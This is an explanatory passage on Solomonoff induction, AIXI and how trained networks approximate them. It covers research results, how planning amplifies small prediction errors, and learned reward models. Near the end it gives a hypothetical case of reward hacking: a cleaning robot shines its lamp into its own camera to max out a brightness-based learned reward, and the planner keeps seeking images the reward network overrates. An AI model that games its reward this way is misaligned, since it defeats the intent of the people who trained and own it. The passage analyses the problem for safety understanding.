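A universal machine fed with random bits produces samples from M. A neural network's forecasts approach M's if it trains on enough of these samples, can represent the solution, and training can find it. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with a small programming language of seven instructions. They ran each random program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. They trained the networks on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences.

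Larger networks generally predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks beat an upper bound on the log loss of Solomonoff induction. The researchers calculated this bound from shortened versions of the programs that produced the sequences. The networks never saw these programs. The researchers describe the bound as loose, so exact Solomonoff induction might still do much better than the networks.

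In a separate experiment on data from random context trees, the largest Transformer matched context tree weighting, which is optimal for such data. (The Transformer is the type of network behind current language models.) Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

The Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on. If each percept is one symbol, the robot would reach the training length after about four and a quarter hours. The network would keep making forecasts after that, but its training would no longer support them.

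The training method also removes the probability that percepts stop. When a program stops producing output, the researchers ignore the rest of the sequence, so the network learns Solomonoff's normalised forecasts. An agent that planned with this network would have no estimate of its chance of dying. The researchers could have kept that information by filling the rest of the sequence with a special symbol.

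A successor, *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), also trains networks on the output of random programs. It uses machines that halt after producing a complete output instead of machines that may print forever.

### The link to language models

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn from examples in their input could be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. They think human text has an advantage over random programs because people write about the tasks people want done. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) goes further, as its title indicates.

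*From AGI to ASI* extends the idea to agents. According to the paper, training a very large network to predict internet text can be seen as approximating universal compression with limited resources. AIXI's design would then be a reason to add explicit planning, for example by spending more computation on search before each answer. The paper concludes that current methods might reach superintelligence without a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but it calls these arguments incomplete and inconclusive and says that a significant gap remains between AIXI and today's practice.

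*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good prediction doesn't show that a network weights programs by their length. For example, M gives slightly more probability to changes after a round number of symbols, but a network that didn't do this could still have almost the same loss.

Even so, a network may favour simple explanations for other reasons. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that, in wide networks, disproportionately many parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Narrow networks are related to short programs, though not the same. The paper recommends measuring how close this bias in untrained networks comes to a universal one.

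Suwandi raises a further problem for the claim about agents. A model trained on whole transcripts learns to predict actions and responses together, as joint AIXI does, but it may not approximate AIXI's mixture, which predicts responses to any given actions. The comparison with AIXI is therefore best supported for prediction. For action, it still lacks evidence that a trained network correctly predicts the responses to actions the agent has not taken.

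### How planning amplifies small errors

Li and Teng showed that a predictor with a tiny average error can still fail badly on a few complicated sources. Suwandi extends their result to agents. If a predictor's loss in training is only η bits above the ideal, its total squared error in an environment μ can be of order

κ · η · 2^K(μ),

where κ measures how much more often the agent takes certain actions than the policy that collected the training data did.

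Suppose the environment has a 10-bit program, and the agent always takes an action that appeared in 1% of training episodes. Then κ is 100 and 2^K(μ) is 1,024, so an excess loss of 0.001 bits allows a total squared error of about 100, ignoring constants. The two factors multiply only if the agent can already tell from its percepts which environment it is in. If all environments look the same until the last percept, the factor of 1,024 no longer applies.

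Another of Suwandi's examples has only two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the risky one with probability 0.4. The model has the correct probability for the safe action but assigns 0.6 to the risky one. If only 1% of the training data involve the risky action, this mistake adds just 0.0012 bits to the average loss. A planner that relies on the model takes the risky action every time and receives 0.1 less reward on average than the safe action would give.

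Underestimates can be just as persistent. If the training data contain only the safe action, a model can have no excess loss and still predict that an excellent alternative would be terrible. The planner then never tests this prediction, like the robot with the dogmatic prior.

The more actions a planner can choose from, the more likely it is to choose one that its model overestimates. Suppose 100 actions are each worth 0.5, and the model's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks an action with the highest estimate, which will almost certainly be 0.6.

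Suwandi also proves a limit on the damage. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's value is at most

δ + √(½ ln 2 · c · η),

where δ is the probability of reaching a situation that the policy visits more than c times as often as the training data did. For c = 100 and η = 0.0001, the second term is about 0.06. Neither term can be dropped. The bound is useful only if the designers can keep δ small, and a planner may have good reason, according to its model, to go where the data are thin.

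One safeguard is to let a person take over when the agent expects to do badly, as in the Golden Handcuffs agent that Ebtekar and Cohen proposed in 2026. Suwandi's analysis implies that if the agent's approximate value is never off by more than 0.06, raising the threshold for deferring by 0.06 ensures that it defers whenever the ideal agent would. But a limit on the average error becomes much weaker after a rare history. If a history occurs in one of every thousand training episodes, the predictor's excess loss after it can be up to a thousand times that limit.

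### Learned rewards and missing rewards

AIXI's definition requires someone or something to supply a reward at every step. People can't rate every trial a system needs in training, so developers often train a second network to predict people's ratings and use its output as the reward.

Suppose the manufacturer trains such a network on 10,000 photographs of floors, each with a rating from the owner. Cleaner floors are brighter in these photographs, so the network learns to return the brightness of the image, which ranges from 0.2 for the dirtiest floor to 0.8 for the cleanest. The robot can earn at most 0.8 by cleaning. If it shines its lamp into its own camera, the image turns white and the network returns 1.

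This reward is defined for every image the camera can produce, and the robot can easily predict it. It no longer matches the intended reward once the robot finds the lamp. A test on ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal the problem, and a robot that moved at random would seldom trigger it. But a planner searches for the highest score among all the images it can bring about, including those where the network's errors are largest.

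AIXI with a real button could also start out believing that its owner rewards brightness. It would try the lamp, receive a 0 and give that hypothesis less weight. The robot with the learned reward is not corrected this way, because the network's score is its reward. The manufacturer could keep asking the owner for ratings and add the white image to the training data with a rating of 0, but the planner would then look for the next image that the network overrates.

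After training, a system may receive no reward at all. In the kind of training Li and Teng analyse, the network's parameters are fixed once it is in use, and it adapts only through the data in its input, which doesn't have to include a reward.

Suppose the manufacturer trains a robot in the showroom with a reward button, then freezes its network and sells it without the button. The robot keeps vacuuming because its training has already determined what it does after each history. If AIXI took the robot's place and the missing button read as 0, it would soon expect almost no reward from vacuuming. Its choices would then depend on the remaining programs in which some untried action brings the rewards back. Like AIXI, the robot has an action for every history, but its percepts no longer contain a reward from which to calculate a value.
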